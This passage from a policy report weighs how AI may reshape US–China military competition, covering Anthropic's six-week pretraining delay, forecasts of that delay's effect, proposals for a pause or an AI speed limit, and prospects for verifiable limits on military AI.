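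Smaller wars will keep providing demonstrations of new military technology, but they mostly affect what armed forces buy. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. A war between the United States and China would put pressure on whole organisations to change. Russia and Ukraine both founded drone branches within four years of the 2022 invasion. But the British army needed more than two years after Dunkirk to learn to beat German armour, so even a desperate service might not finish integrating AI by 2030.

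#### Companies that hold back

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to better protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

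Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both could be right, because a company can lose six weeks on one large training run while its smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue.

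The six-week delay should hardly affect armed forces, because it is about a fifth of the time ChatGPT took to reach the portal and the Pentagon has eight other suppliers. A longer delay by every American company could matter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposals for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI also wants to slow the pace. But a shared pause of more than a year could use up the American lead over China. Lifland therefore thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

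The security measures at American companies may preserve more of the US lead in the military race than the weeks of delay take away. A stolen model would give a rival in a day what it might otherwise need months to build.

#### Limits on use

A joint statement is about as likely as not. Presidents Trump and Xi have already discussed human control, and they could model a statement on the principle on nuclear weapons that Xi and President Biden agreed on in 2024. Neither side would give up much by signing, as long as the wording leaves both free to build what they want.

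An agreement that names particular decisions is less likely, because it would be hard to verify. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked partly because navies could count one another's battleships. Governments cannot count software that way, but they may be able to count launchers, production lines and large autonomous aircraft. A limit on those would be easier to verify than a promise about human judgment, though it would leave out most small drones and nearly all cyber operations.
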